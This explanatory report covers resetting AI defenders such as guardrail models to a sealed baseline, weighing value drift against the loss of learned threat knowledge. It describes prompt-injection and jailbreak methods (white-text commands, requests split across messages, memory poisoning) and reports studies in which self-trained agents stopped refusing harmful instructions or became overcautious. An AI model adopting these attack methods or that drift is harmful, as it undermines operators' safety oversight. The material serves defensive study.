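# Losing Threat Knowledge When AI Defenders Are Reset to a Baseline

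## What a reset restores and what it erases

An AI defender is an AI system that detects, blocks or responds to attacks. Some defenders only classify, as a malware detector does, while others act, for instance by closing a connection or suspending an account. Attackers keep changing their methods, so an operator has good reason to let a defender keep learning after approving it. That learning can also change the defender in ways nobody approved. An operator who worries about this may reset the defender, replacing all or part of the running system with a sealed copy of the approved version, called the baseline. The drawback is that the baseline lacks everything the defender has learned about attackers since it was approved.

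A hypothetical bank has a customer-service chatbot. In January its security team approves a guardrail, a separate model that screens what goes into the chatbot and what comes out, and seals a copy. Over the spring the guardrail learns to catch several attacks that nobody had seen in January. One hides commands in white text inside uploaded bank statements. Another, a jailbreak (a prompt written to get a model to do what it should refuse), splits one forbidden request across six harmless-looking messages. The guardrail also becomes laxer, because it learns from staff feedback and hurried staff keep overruling its alarms. An audit in June finds the problem, and the team restores the January copy. This fixes the laxness but also erases what the guardrail learned about the new attacks, so the next bank statement with commands hidden in white text gets through.

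The guardrail's lessons about white text and split requests are threat knowledge, meaning anything a defender has learned since the baseline that helps it recognise or counter attacks. Its laxness is value drift, a change in a defender's aims or limits that nobody approved. The reset removed both. Each white-text attack is now a negative flip, a case the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The guardrail's attack success rate, the share of attacks it lets through, may well rise on the day it returns to its approved limits. Its false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks, can also rise if the guardrail had spent part of the spring learning which odd-looking requests were innocent.

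### Where the learning sits

How much the June reset deletes depends on where the guardrail stored what it learned. Traditionally, this is in the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Engineers can instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, which takes less computing power. This leaves the original weights unchanged, and the adapter can be detached later. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptation of Agentic AI* that one popular kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation, typically performs as well as full fine-tuning while changing under 1% of the parameters.

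An AI system can also learn by changing its harness instead of its model's weights. The harness is everything around the weights that shapes the model's behaviour. *Harness Continual Learning* (Kang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes prompts, memories, tools, skills and routing rules in it. Skills are reusable procedures written as text or code. The agent in *Memento-Skills* (2026) never changes its weights, and after a failure it rewrites the skill file most responsible. Similarly, the guardrail model in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reads the operator's policy each time it classifies a message, so the operator can change the rules by editing that document.

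An external memory stores information outside the model's weights, such as notes on past attacks, and the defender retrieves entries from it when it acts. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit as turning recall into recognition, because the model looks a fact up instead of reproducing it from its weights. An attack archive holds training data, such as labelled examples of past attacks or copies of past attackers. It is not part of the running defender, so a reset doesn't erase it as long as the operator stores it somewhere else.

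| Kind of reset | Weights | Adapter | Prompt and skills | External memory | Attack archive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restore the weights | wiped | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Detach the adapter | kept | wiped | kept | kept | kept |
| Restore prompt and skills | kept | kept | wiped | kept | kept |
| Clear the memory | kept | kept | kept | wiped | kept |
| Restore the whole system | wiped | wiped | wiped | wiped | kept if stored elsewhere |

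("Wiped" means that whatever the defender learned there since the baseline is gone.)

Partial resets are messier in practice. An adapter trained on top of altered weights may misbehave once the operator restores the original weights. Learning also gets copied from place to place. In the system that Kang and colleagues built, a language model condenses raw records into summaries and summaries into skills, so clearing the records leaves the skills made from them in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a pool of 683 papers and found only sparse evidence on repairing such derived material.

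An operator can also restore the wrong part of an agent. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that a coding agent's attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6% when it was given a memory of its own past strategies. Its weights had not changed, so restoring them would not have lowered the rate.

Selective removal is hardest when what a system has learned is stored in its weights. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an operator can delete a harmful document from a retrieval store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The weights behind safe conduct also aren't separate from those behind skill. If the bank's guardrail learned about white text and learned to be lax in the same weights, the bank can't remove the laxness without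 also losing what the guardrail learned about white text.

### Why operators reset anyway

Value drift is the main reason to reset a defender, and there is fairly good evidence that it happens. Shao and colleagues compared open models before and after self-training, in which a model trains on tasks it has generated itself. Safety scores fell in every model that had trained on its own data. In a separate run of 200 training steps, checked every ten steps, safety declined gradually, with no single step responsible. One computer-using agent had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. After self-training, with no attacker involved, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the sites. Failing to avoid phishing sites would be disastrous in a defender.

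*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe even when they learned only from benign experience. Giving them experience of refusing helped, but they then refused too much, which for a guardrail would be drift in the other direction.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift that builds up over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly in any single one. It cites simulations in which behaviour had diverged significantly after roughly 1,000 interactions, but describes the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. A busy guardrail screens that many messages in a morning, but the figure would apply only if the guardrail learned from all of them.

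A reset also gives the operator back a system that somebody has tested. An evaluation done in January describes the January weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that if a model keeps learning after deployment, its users get a different model from the one the evaluators saw. Restoring the baseline makes the January report an accurate description of the model again, but the report still covers only attackers as they were in January.

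The argument for using resets against unnoticed tampering comes from older work on computer networks. In *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, Castro and Liskov designed a service that runs copies of itself on several machines and keeps working when some copies behave arbitrarily because of a bug or an attacker. The journal version, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explains that the system recovers its copies periodically even if there is no reason to suspect them. The service can then survive any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the copies become faulty within one short window.

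An attacker can tamper with more in a learning defender than in an ordinary server. In memory poisoning, for example, the attacker plants false or malicious entries in the defender's memory. A scheduled reset limits how long such an entry can do harm, provided that the reset covers the memory. The comparison with servers is imperfect, though, because when one machine in a replicated service recovers, the others still hold the service's current state. The bank has only one guardrail, so no other copy holds what it learned in the spring.

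The remaining reason for a reset concerns the model's ability to learn rather than its values. A network that trains for long enough on changing data can get worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each of which involved telling two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88% correct on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no nonlinear hidden layers, or worse. Putting back a less-trained copy restores whatever ability to learn that copy had, and *FIRE* (2026) lists reinitialising weights among the established countermeasures.

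Plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data, is currently a weak reason to reset a language-model defender. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) found the effect in GPT-style models of 5 million to 314 million parameters, and they expect that size alone will not prevent it. But it set in later in larger models. Their 83-million-parameter model began to deteriorate only after seven cycles through eight languages, or 280 billion tokens (word fragments) of training. Fine-tuning a guardrail on a few thousand attacks involves far less training. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also reports that the problem is smaller when the data change gradually than when they change abruptly, as they do in most experiments.

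### How new learning overwrites old

Stability means keeping what a system has learned, and plasticity means being able to learn more. The two conflict wherever old and new lessons use the same weights.

Suppose a toy guardrail gives a message the score *w* if it contains a long encoded string, and blocks the message if the score is above zero. In March the guardrail is trained on an attack that hides commands in such strings. The target score is +1, so training minimises (*w* − 1)² and ends at *w* = 1. In April customers start sending harmless log files full of encoded strings. The target for these is −1, so training now minimises (*w* + 1)². With a learning rate of 0.1, *w* goes from 1 to 0.6, then 0.28, 0.02 and −0.18. After four steps on harmless files, the guardrail lets the March attack through.

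An engineer can hold *w* back by adding a penalty, λ(*w* − 1)², for straying from its March value. Training then settles at

*w* = (λ − 1) / (λ + 1).

With λ = 0, the model retains nothing of the March lesson, and with λ very large, it never learns the April lesson. Setting λ = 1 gives *w* = 0, so the model can't distinguish between any inputs. This is a simple case of the stability-plasticity tradeoff, in which a single weight has to meet two conflicting demands and λ only determines which one it fails to meet.

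Real networks have more weights, so the forgetting is often avoidable. Suppose the guardrail has a second weight, *v*, that counts only when the file is a log. The attack still scores *w*, while a harmless log scores *w* + *v*. Setting *w* = 1 and *v* = −2 gets both cases exactly right. But training on logs alone, starting from *w* = 1 and *v* = 0, moves both weights by equal amounts and stops at *w* = 0, *v* = −1. The guardrail then passes both the logs and the attack. Mixing March examples into the April training, which engineers call replay, would have led to the correct weights.

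Catastrophic forgetting is a more severe form of the same loss, in which a network trained on something new sharply loses what it learned earlier. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990. Robert French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) recounts the best-known experiment, in which McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network 17 sums involving the number one until it answered them all correctly, then began teaching it sums involving two. Correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also forget old word pairs when they learn new ones, but gradually. French attributes the difference to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise.

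A defender with frozen weights can still forget. Kang and colleagues show that an edit to a prompt, memory or routing rule can break something that used to work, which they call harness-level forgetting. They ran a frozen model through six kinds of simulated household task. One version accepted any valid harness update that helped with the current task, and it lost 10.94% on average from its best scores on earlier tasks. Another version rejected every update that broke even one of a sample of old cases, and it lost 2.64%. The second version's final success rate was only slightly lower, at 61.74% compared with 62.98%.

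### Overwriting, deletion and a declining ability to learn

People use the word "forgetting" for losses that need different remedies.

Overwriting, which happened to the toy guardrail, often leaves traces of the old knowledge. French describes work by Hetherington and Seidenberg in which networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly, though later studies found deeper forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for language models, in which part of the measured decline was recoverable. An operator who finds that a defender has overwritten its knowledge of an attack may therefore be able to restore it with a little retraining.

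A reset leaves no trace of later learning in the parts it restores. The January weights were saved before the guardrail was trained on any white-text attacks, so nothing in them beyond general skill would help it relearn to detect one. If the bank kept no examples, the guardrail has to learn from the next live attacks.

A declining ability to learn is a different problem, because it can occur without the defender losing anything it already knows. The guardrail might still catch every attack from the spring but take far longer to learn the next one, so testing it on old attacks would not reveal the decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured the decline by copying the model, training the copy on a language it had never seen, recording how fast it improved, and discarding it.

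A reset restores a defender's ability to learn by deleting what it has learned since the baseline. It can also recover earlier knowledge that the later training overwrote. If the bank restores the January copy of its guardrail, it may find that the guardrail handles some old attacks better than it did after the spring's training, but handles all the recent ones worse.

### A fixed core with updatable knowledge

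One option is to store a defender's values separately from its threat knowledge. Operators would keep a value core, the part meant to fix the defender's aims and limits, unchanged while other parts learn about threats. In principle, they could then restore the core as often as they like without erasing that knowledge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes something close to this, with "stable" components that encode safety behaviour and "plastic" ones that learn, but concedes that nobody has fully developed it. Parts of the design exist. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that may rewrite its own code and prompts but cannot delete or demote the first five principles of its written constitution, and whose operator can always roll it back. In *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026) froze the main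 modules of their robots after the laboratory stage and wrote all later learning into a separate memory. In simulation, learning new tasks lowered performance on earlier ones by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for a low-rank adapter. However, the frozen modules hold skills rather than values. Freezing a core also guarantees only that the core stays the same, and behaviour can still change. The coding agent whose attack success rate rose to 20.6% had frozen weights throughout.

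Few studies have directly tested resets on defenders that have values to protect, so most of the evidence comes from related systems. Research on guardrail models and malware detectors shows how fast protection decays as attacks change, but a malware detector has few, if any, aims that could drift. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, provides controlled experiments on resetting networks, but those programs have no approved values to return to. Agents with memory most resemble the bank's guardrail, but studies of them focus far more on how they go wrong than on how to restore them.

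## Which threat knowledge is still worth keeping

The bank's June reset does little harm if nobody ever hides commands in white text again. Whether threat knowledge is worth keeping across a reset depends partly on how often old attacks come back. Many do in network security and Android malware, which have the longest records. The record for jailbreaks is shorter and harder to interpret.

### Old flaws that attackers still use

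GreyNoise, a security company, runs sensors across the internet that log attempts to break into exposed systems. For GreyNoise's *A Blindspot in Cyber Defense* (2025), the company took software flaws published between 2010 and 2020 that attackers were known to exploit, and looked at the activity against them from November 2024 to March 2025. Attackers went after some of these flaws without a break. GreyNoise calls them "Eternal", and its example is the flaw in Apache Struts (a toolkit for building web applications) behind the Equifax breach, which attackers were still trying eight years later. It calls the others "resurgent", because exploitation stops and then resumes, and sorts them into three categories:

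- Utility flaws see frequent use with occasional breaks.
- Periodic flaws see bursts of attacks at irregular intervals. Most have such similar attack patterns that GreyNoise suspects the same attackers, or similar networks of hijacked machines.
- Black Swan flaws lie dormant for long periods, then see brief and sporadic exploitation.

A Black Swan is difficult for anyone deciding what to forget, because a count of recent sightings would make it look safe to drop. But five months is a short period for judging dormancy, and the categories can't show whether an attack returns after several quiet years. GreyNoise also reports that attackers sometimes first exploit a flaw years after its publication, but this isn't evidence that old attacks return. GreyNoise is a vendor reporting its own sensor data, and it has a commercial interest in the real-time monitoring it recommends.

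Cisco Talos, the threat research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, has the same conflict of interest and reports similar findings. Its *2025 Talos Year in Review* ranks flaws by how heavily attackers targeted them. React2Shell, which had been public for only three weeks, ranked first, and a flaw that had been public for 12 years ranked seventh. Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old* also cites Talos's figure that nearly 40% of the most targeted flaws affected devices that their makers no longer support.

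These figures suggest that successful attack methods tend to stay in use for a long time. If the bank's guardrail learned about an attack in March, attackers will probably still be using it in July. The figures measure age, so they don't show that attacks stopped and resumed, and many of these flaws probably never went out of use. A baseline approved in January may well cover a flaw from a decade ago anyway.

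According to Cisco Talos, attackers now choose targets less by a flaw's age than by how exposed and exploitable it is. Old devices stay in service because replacing them disrupts the business. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise told Cybersecurity Dive that old flaws also appeal to attackers because they are well documented, exploits for them cost less on criminal markets, and defenders often don't monitor them. If attackers prefer what defenders have stopped watching for, deleting a defence may make the attack it stopped more likely to return.

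The comparison is limited because a guardrail doesn't protect unpatched routers. The bank's equivalent of such a router is the chatbot behind the guardrail, and the trick remains worth trying as long as the chatbot obeys commands in white text. Phishing is a closer comparison because it also works through language. Help Net Security reports that about 60% of the top phishing subject terms in 2025 matched those of 2024, including words about invoices, payments and meetings.

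### A few malware families with long careers

A malware family is a group of malicious programs that share code or behaviour. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) argues that a fairly small number of Android malware families dominate for several years. Malware developers keep releasing variants of these families, so old samples still represent current threats.

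There is decent evidence that malware samples are concentrated in a few families. *AndroTruth* (2025) compiled samples from technical reports covering nearly a decade. The ten largest families made up 52.48% of them, while 91 families had fewer than ten samples each. An operator could cover about half of that collection by retaining knowledge of those ten families.

The evidence on how long malware families last is more mixed. *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (2021) tracked harmful apps on users' devices. Of the 20 most common families, 16 spent at least six months above their own monthly average of active files. But most of the families rose and then faded in a bell curve, perhaps because security companies got better at catching them. *Eight Years of Rider Measurement in the Android Malware Ecosystem* (2018) counted the quarters in which each family appeared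 and found that one of the longest-lived was spread very evenly over time.

A family that has faded may still return. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, assembled 858,859 Android apps, both harmless and malicious, from 2013 to 2025. Three of their largest malware families nearly disappeared for two years and then came back:

| Samples per year | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
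| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dowgin | 11,824 | 2,259 | 32 | 17 | 980 | 570 | 0 |
| kuguo | 3,304 | 4,025 | 3 | 8 | 679 | 774 | 0 |
| gappusin | 931 | 1,659 | 3 | 5 | 676 | 336 | 0 |

On these numbers, an operator who deleted everything about dowgin at the end of 2018 would have needed it again within a year. But the pattern may not be reliable, because all three families vanish and return in the same years, which could reflect a change in how the apps were collected or labelled. The zeros for 2024 are no more reliable, because the dataset has only 760 malicious apps from that year, compared with 46,553 from 2019.

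### Jailbreaks that change gradually

In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on one month of prompts from early 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, so its original knowledge went out of date but remained mostly useful.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts, and retraining on weekly human labels did no better. This works only if new jailbreaks look enough like old ones for the detector to label them correctly. Knowledge of an old jailbreak can therefore be worth keeping even if nobody reuses its wording, because it helps the detector recognise the next variant. They expect the method to fail when a completely new technique appears suddenly.

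The study's data probably overstate how long jailbreaks last. The researchers simulated about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks by drawing from 76 prompts on a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. Half of the draws favoured prompts with the most accumulated votes, so the sampling itself made popular old prompts keep reappearing. The study also left out attacks spread over several messages, like the split requests that the bank faced, and its data are from 2023, which is old for this field.

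### Attackers who cycle

An attacker who knows that a defender forgets can take advantage of it. Suppose the two play rock-paper-scissors, and the defender remembers only the latest attack and prepares the move that beats it. The attacker opens with rock, and play continues like this:

| Round | Defender remembers | Defender plays | Attacker plays | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | rock | paper | scissors | attacker |
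| 3 | scissors | rock | paper | attacker |
| 4 | paper | scissors | rock | attacker |
| 5 | rock | paper | scissors | attacker |

The attacker wins every round by repeating the same cycle, even though the defender learns the right lesson from each defeat.

A defender that picks at random among all three moves breaks even on average. If a reset deletes paper, the defender can only play rock with some probability *p* and scissors the rest of the time. With a win scored as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, its average score is *p* − 1 against rock and 1 − 2*p* against paper. Raising *p* improves the first score and worsens the second, so the defender's worst-case score is highest where the two are equal, at *p* = 2/3, and it loses a third of a point per round. If another reset leaves it with only one move, it loses a full point per round. Forgetting the second move lowers its score by twice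 as much as forgetting the first, so the value of a piece of threat knowledge depends on what else the defender still knows.

The bank's guardrail's task is easier because it can usually check for white text and split requests at the same time. An attacker who cycles through methods gains only while the guardrail relearns. Suppose relearning takes 50 successful attacks, and the attacker rotates monthly among three methods for a year. A guardrail that retains only the latest method lets through 12 × 50 = 600 attacks, while one that retains all three lets through 3 × 50 = 150. Operators can prepare for cycling by training against archived opponents, but attackers can do more damage by timing their switches to the reset schedule.

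In *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Rivas and Piplai (2026) tested four attacking programs against a detector that labels network traffic as harmless or malicious. Each attacker learned by trial and error to disguise malicious traffic, earning one reward for evading the detector and another for using disguises unlike the others'. They attacked in turn, and after each attack a defending program chose how to retrain the detector.

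In one set of runs, the four attacks cut the detector's accuracy to 89%, 35%, 7% and 4%. Retraining restored it to between 88% and 98% each time, but the next attacker lowered it again. Rivas and Piplai attribute these drops to the novelty of each strategy, but another of their experiments complicates that explanation. In that experiment, each attacker had three rounds in a row, and the first attacker alone cut accuracy to 89%, then 32%, then 5%, even though the detector retrained against it between rounds.

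The experiments also don't clearly test what happens when an old strategy returns. One run appears to alternate two attackers, and accuracy fell to 10% when the first came back, compared with 89% after its opening attack. But the attackers relearned their disguises each round, so the returning one may have used a new disguise. The study is good evidence that varied attackers can repeatedly lower the accuracy of a detector even as it retrains, but much weaker evidence about how much of the damage comes from forgetting.

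### The case for letting knowledge go

Old knowledge can cause false alarms. The toy guardrail that learned to block encoded strings in March wrongly blocked customers' log files in April. How often this happens in practice is less clear, and in one study old knowledge became much less useful without causing more false alarms. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, trained Android malware detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later ones. The best detector's F1 score, which combines how much malware it catches with how many of its alarms are correct, fell from about 97% on apps from the training years to about 47% on apps from 2018 to 2025. The share of malware it missed rose from 1.7% to 64%, while the share of harmless apps it flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.3%.

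Keeping old threat knowledge also takes up storage and memory. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program maintained by Cisco Talos, had been accumulating signatures (patterns that identify known malware) since 2002. In late 2025, ClamAV (2025) announced that it would retire signatures that had matched little in its own and its partners' data over an extended period. This roughly halved its main database, from 163 MB, and the team expected memory use to fall by as much as 25%. Talos retired much of its old threat knowledge even though it had found a 12-year-old flaw among the year's top targets.

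The two positions are compatible because ClamAV can reverse its decision. The team still checks how often retired signatures would match and has committed to reintroducing them as needed. In *ClamAV Signature Retirement Announcement*, Bell (2025) told users that the team was working on a sustainable way to provide the retired signatures and planned to add future retirements to the same database. For a neural network, the problem is overwriting rather than a larger file.

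Some knowledge describes things that no longer exist. GreyNoise warns that a fixed list of attackers' internet addresses becomes useless when new addresses start exploiting the same flaw, so knowing how an attack works tends to stay useful longer than knowing who sent it. The value of knowledge also depends on the operator's own systems. If the bank stops accepting uploaded statements, it has little use for a lesson about white text in them, even if the trick remains popular elsewhere. The Talos figures about obsolete devices are also irrelevant to a company that owns none, though it should check, since old components often sit unnoticed inside newer software.

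### Keep active, archive or discard

An operator can sort threat knowledge by three quantities: the chance *p* that the attack returns before the next review, the damage *d* from each missed attack, and the number *n* of attacks missed before the defender relearns. If the operator discards a lesson, the expected damage is *p* × *n* × *d*. Archiving examples of the attack reduces *n* but requires some upkeep. Keeping the lesson active prevents most of the misses but causes false alarms and uses computing resources.

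Relearning can be quick. In *Adapting Under Fire*, Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) had an attacking program and a defending program take turns adapting to each other on network traffic. The defender raised the detector's accuracy by 30% in two or three updates of 25 to 30 samples each. But someone has to find and label those samples. In the paper's motivating scenario, analysts at a financial company identify the malicious traffic only hours later, after a spike in failed transactions.

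Suppose the bank loses $2,000 from each missed attack. Without stored examples, its guardrail misses 50 attacks before relearning, and with them it misses 10. Archiving a lesson costs $200 per review period. The other numbers in this table are also invented:

| Lesson | Chance of return | Cost if active | Cost if archived | Cost if discarded | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White text in statements | 60% | $3,000 | $12,200 | $60,000 | keep active |
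| Commands in encoded strings | 5% | $4,000 | $1,200 | $5,000 | archive |
| Addresses used by spring's attackers | 0.1% | $500 | $220 | $100 | discard |

The chance that an attack will return is the hardest number to estimate, as Black Swan flaws and the dowgin counts show, but the bank often doesn't need a precise figure. For the encoded strings, archiving is the cheapest choice at any chance of return between 0.25% and 19%. Higher damage per attack lowers both limits, so an operator should keep a lesson active even against an unlikely attack if a single miss would be disastrous.

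Archiving saves money only if somebody notices when the attack returns. ClamAV's team still compares retired signatures with incoming data to check for this. The bank could do the same by running a separate detector, trained on its archived attacks, over a sample of each day's messages. Its false alarms would take some of an analyst's time but wouldn't block any customers.

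## Measuring the protection a reset removes

The bank has so far guessed how many attacks its guardrail would miss without a given lesson. It can measure this instead by comparing the June guardrail with the January baseline in tests before resetting anything.

The bank first freezes a copy of the June guardrail, including any adapter, prompt and memory, and switches off learning so that the test doesn't change it. It then runs the frozen copy and the baseline on the same three sets of messages: attacks from before January, attacks from the spring, and harmless messages from both periods. Every message needs a date, and every attack also needs a type. There may be many types. Sangfor, a security company, had 15 new threat scenarios to add to its production guardrail between April and June 2026, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026).

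Someone other than the staff whose feedback made the guardrail lax should label the messages. Otherwise the test would score the laxness as correct and count its removal against the reset.

The bank then compares the two models' verdicts on each message. A message is a negative flip if the June model was right and the January model is wrong, and a positive flip if the reverse is true. The January model is older, but it counts as the new version here because it is the one going into service.

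The bank should also log the guardrail's verdicts separately from the chatbot's refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent 100 disguised harmful requests at a time to models behind a guardrail. The guardrail blocked 28 to 30 of them, and the models refused another 34 to 44. Anyone counting only total refusals would have credited the guardrail with the models' refusals too, and might not notice if a reset made the guardrail worse. False refusals can be misattributed in the same way. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a prompt that primed a model to refuse blocked nothing harmful, but the model refused 39% of harmless test requests with the prompt and 8% without it.

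### Forgetting and negative flips

Researchers usually measure forgetting as a fall in accuracy. If *A* is the share of a test set that a version gets right, then

forgetting = (highest *A* of any earlier version) − (*A* of the new version).

The negative flip rate, which Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined in *Positive-Congruent Training*, instead counts individual cases:

NFR = (negative flips) / (all cases in the set).

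The positive flip rate, PFR, is the same fraction for positive flips. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* shows how the measures are related. Suppose that the version being replaced was also the best so far on this set. The new version loses the negative flips and gains the positive ones, so

*A*(new) = *A*(old) − NFR + PFR.

Forgetting is *A*(old) − *A*(new), which gives

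forgetting = NFR − PFR.

Forgetting is therefore a net figure, and gains on some cases can cancel losses on others. Suppose the bank tests two possible replacements for the June guardrail on ten attacks:

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June guardrail | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 |
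| Replacement A | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 |
| Replacement B | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 7 |

Both replacements catch seven attacks, so both have zero forgetting. But A has one negative flip in ten cases (NFR = 0.1, PFR = 0.1) and B has three (NFR = 0.3, PFR = 0.3). If attacks 1 to 3 all hide commands in white text, B has stopped catching that method altogether.

Some flips happen by chance. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. A sealed baseline avoids this problem because nobody retrains it. But if the bank compares the June guardrail with a newly retrained one, it should train several copies to see how much they vary. Language models have negative flips too, and *MUSCLE*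 (2024) found more of them when an update improved the model less.

A reset can also make an attack easier to disguise, even if the defender still catches the original version. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats this loss of robustness as a separate kind of negative flip. The bank could check for it by testing several rewordings of each attack.

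### Malware that detectors stop catching

The most direct evidence on negative flips in defenders comes from the Android study that derived the formula above. The study calls negative flips on malware "security regression" and uses two dated collections of harmless and malicious apps. One, ELSA, has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The other, which Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) assembled for *TESSERACT*, has 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018.

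The researchers updated each detector on three months of apps at a time, then tested it on apps from that period and all earlier periods. Most of the detectors were linear classifiers or small neural networks that used a list of an app's features, such as the permissions it requests. A deeper network used the app's program instructions as input. The researchers tried fine-tuning on only the newest apps, retraining on all apps so far, and five continual-learning methods, which are techniques for learning new data without losing the old.

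With plain fine-tuning on ELSA, the small network newly missed an average of 3.17% of the test malware after each update. Three of the five continual-learning methods did slightly worse, and linear classifiers reached 6.44%. The paper's overall figure is up to 3–6% of malware going undetected again after an update. Retraining the small network on all the data reduced its rate to 1.16%. Harmless apps were newly flagged as malware much less often, at under 0.5% for the small network.

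These rates describe single updates meant to improve a detector. Resetting the bank's detector would undo a whole spring of learning at once, so the negative flip rate on recent attacks could be far higher.

The study's remedy is a training penalty that Yan and colleagues devised for image classifiers. For each training example, it adds

λ × (α + β*c*) × ½(new output − old output)²

to the quantity that training minimises. Here *c* is 1 if the old version got the example right and 0 if it got it wrong. The researchers set α to 1 and β to 0.5, so that a departure from the old output costs 50% more where the old version was right. This roughly halved the negative flip rate in many of the tests, and sometimes did better. But the detectors usually caught less malware overall:

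| Plain fine-tuning, without → with the penalty | Malware newly missed | Malware caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small network, ELSA | 3.17% → 1.05% | 84.0% → 83.7% |
| Small network, 2014–2018 apps | 2.92% → 1.75% | 84.9% → 81.3% |
| Small network, 2014–2018 apps, current and later periods only | 2.09% → 0.76% | 70.8% → 61.9% |
| Deeper network, ELSA | 7.08% → 3.35% | 76.3% → 63.9% |

The last two rows show a bad trade for most defenders. More consistent mistakes don't make a detector safer if it catches 12 points less malware. The researchers suggest that performance on new threats may matter more where malware soon becomes obsolete.

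The penalty helped less when detectors had to name which of 100 families a malicious app belonged to. The negative flip rate fell from 9.76% to 7.42% with one method but barely changed from about 19% with another.

The bank could use the penalty after a reset by retraining the January copy with the June guardrail as the "old version". But with α at 1, the penalty would pull the copy towards June's verdicts even where June was wrong, bringing back some of the laxness. Setting α to 0 limits the penalty to examples that June got right, but identifying them still requires accurate labels, which the study assumes.

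### Earlier results on forgetting

In 2022, forgetting in malware classifiers looked close to unsolved. Rahman, Wright and Coull (2022), in *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification*, tested 11 continual-learning methods on two collections: Drebin, which contains Android malware, and EMBER, which contains data on a million Windows files. They set up three scenarios:

- **New months.** The classifier decides whether a file is malicious, and each update adds a month of files.
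- **New families.** The classifier names the malware family, and each update adds families to the list.
- **Known groups.** Updates again add families, but someone tells the classifier which small group a sample belongs to, so it only has to choose within that group.

The table shows average accuracy across the updates. "No method" means training only on the newest data.

| Scenario | No method | Worst method | Best method | Retraining on everything |
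| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New months, EMBER | 93.1% | 75.9% | 93.4% | 95.9% |
| New families, Drebin | 45.3% | 27.8% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| New families, EMBER | 26.6% | 8.4% | 62.8% | 87.7% |
| Known groups, Drebin | 85.3% | 83.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Known groups, EMBER | 75.7% | 73.6% | 94.0% | 97.1% |

Several methods did worse than doing nothing. The 8.4% figure is for elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Only iCaRL, which stores typical examples of each family and replays them, did well with new families. In the new-months scenario, replaying a random 20% of the old data worked better than any of the 11 methods and took half the training time of full retraining.

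The new-months scenario most resembles the bank's guardrail, which also gives a yes-or-no verdict on a changing stream. Forgetting was mild in that scenario, since even a classifier with no protection against it averaged 93.1%. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary updates, but EMBER's test covers only one year and doesn't measure the effect of deleting the updates.

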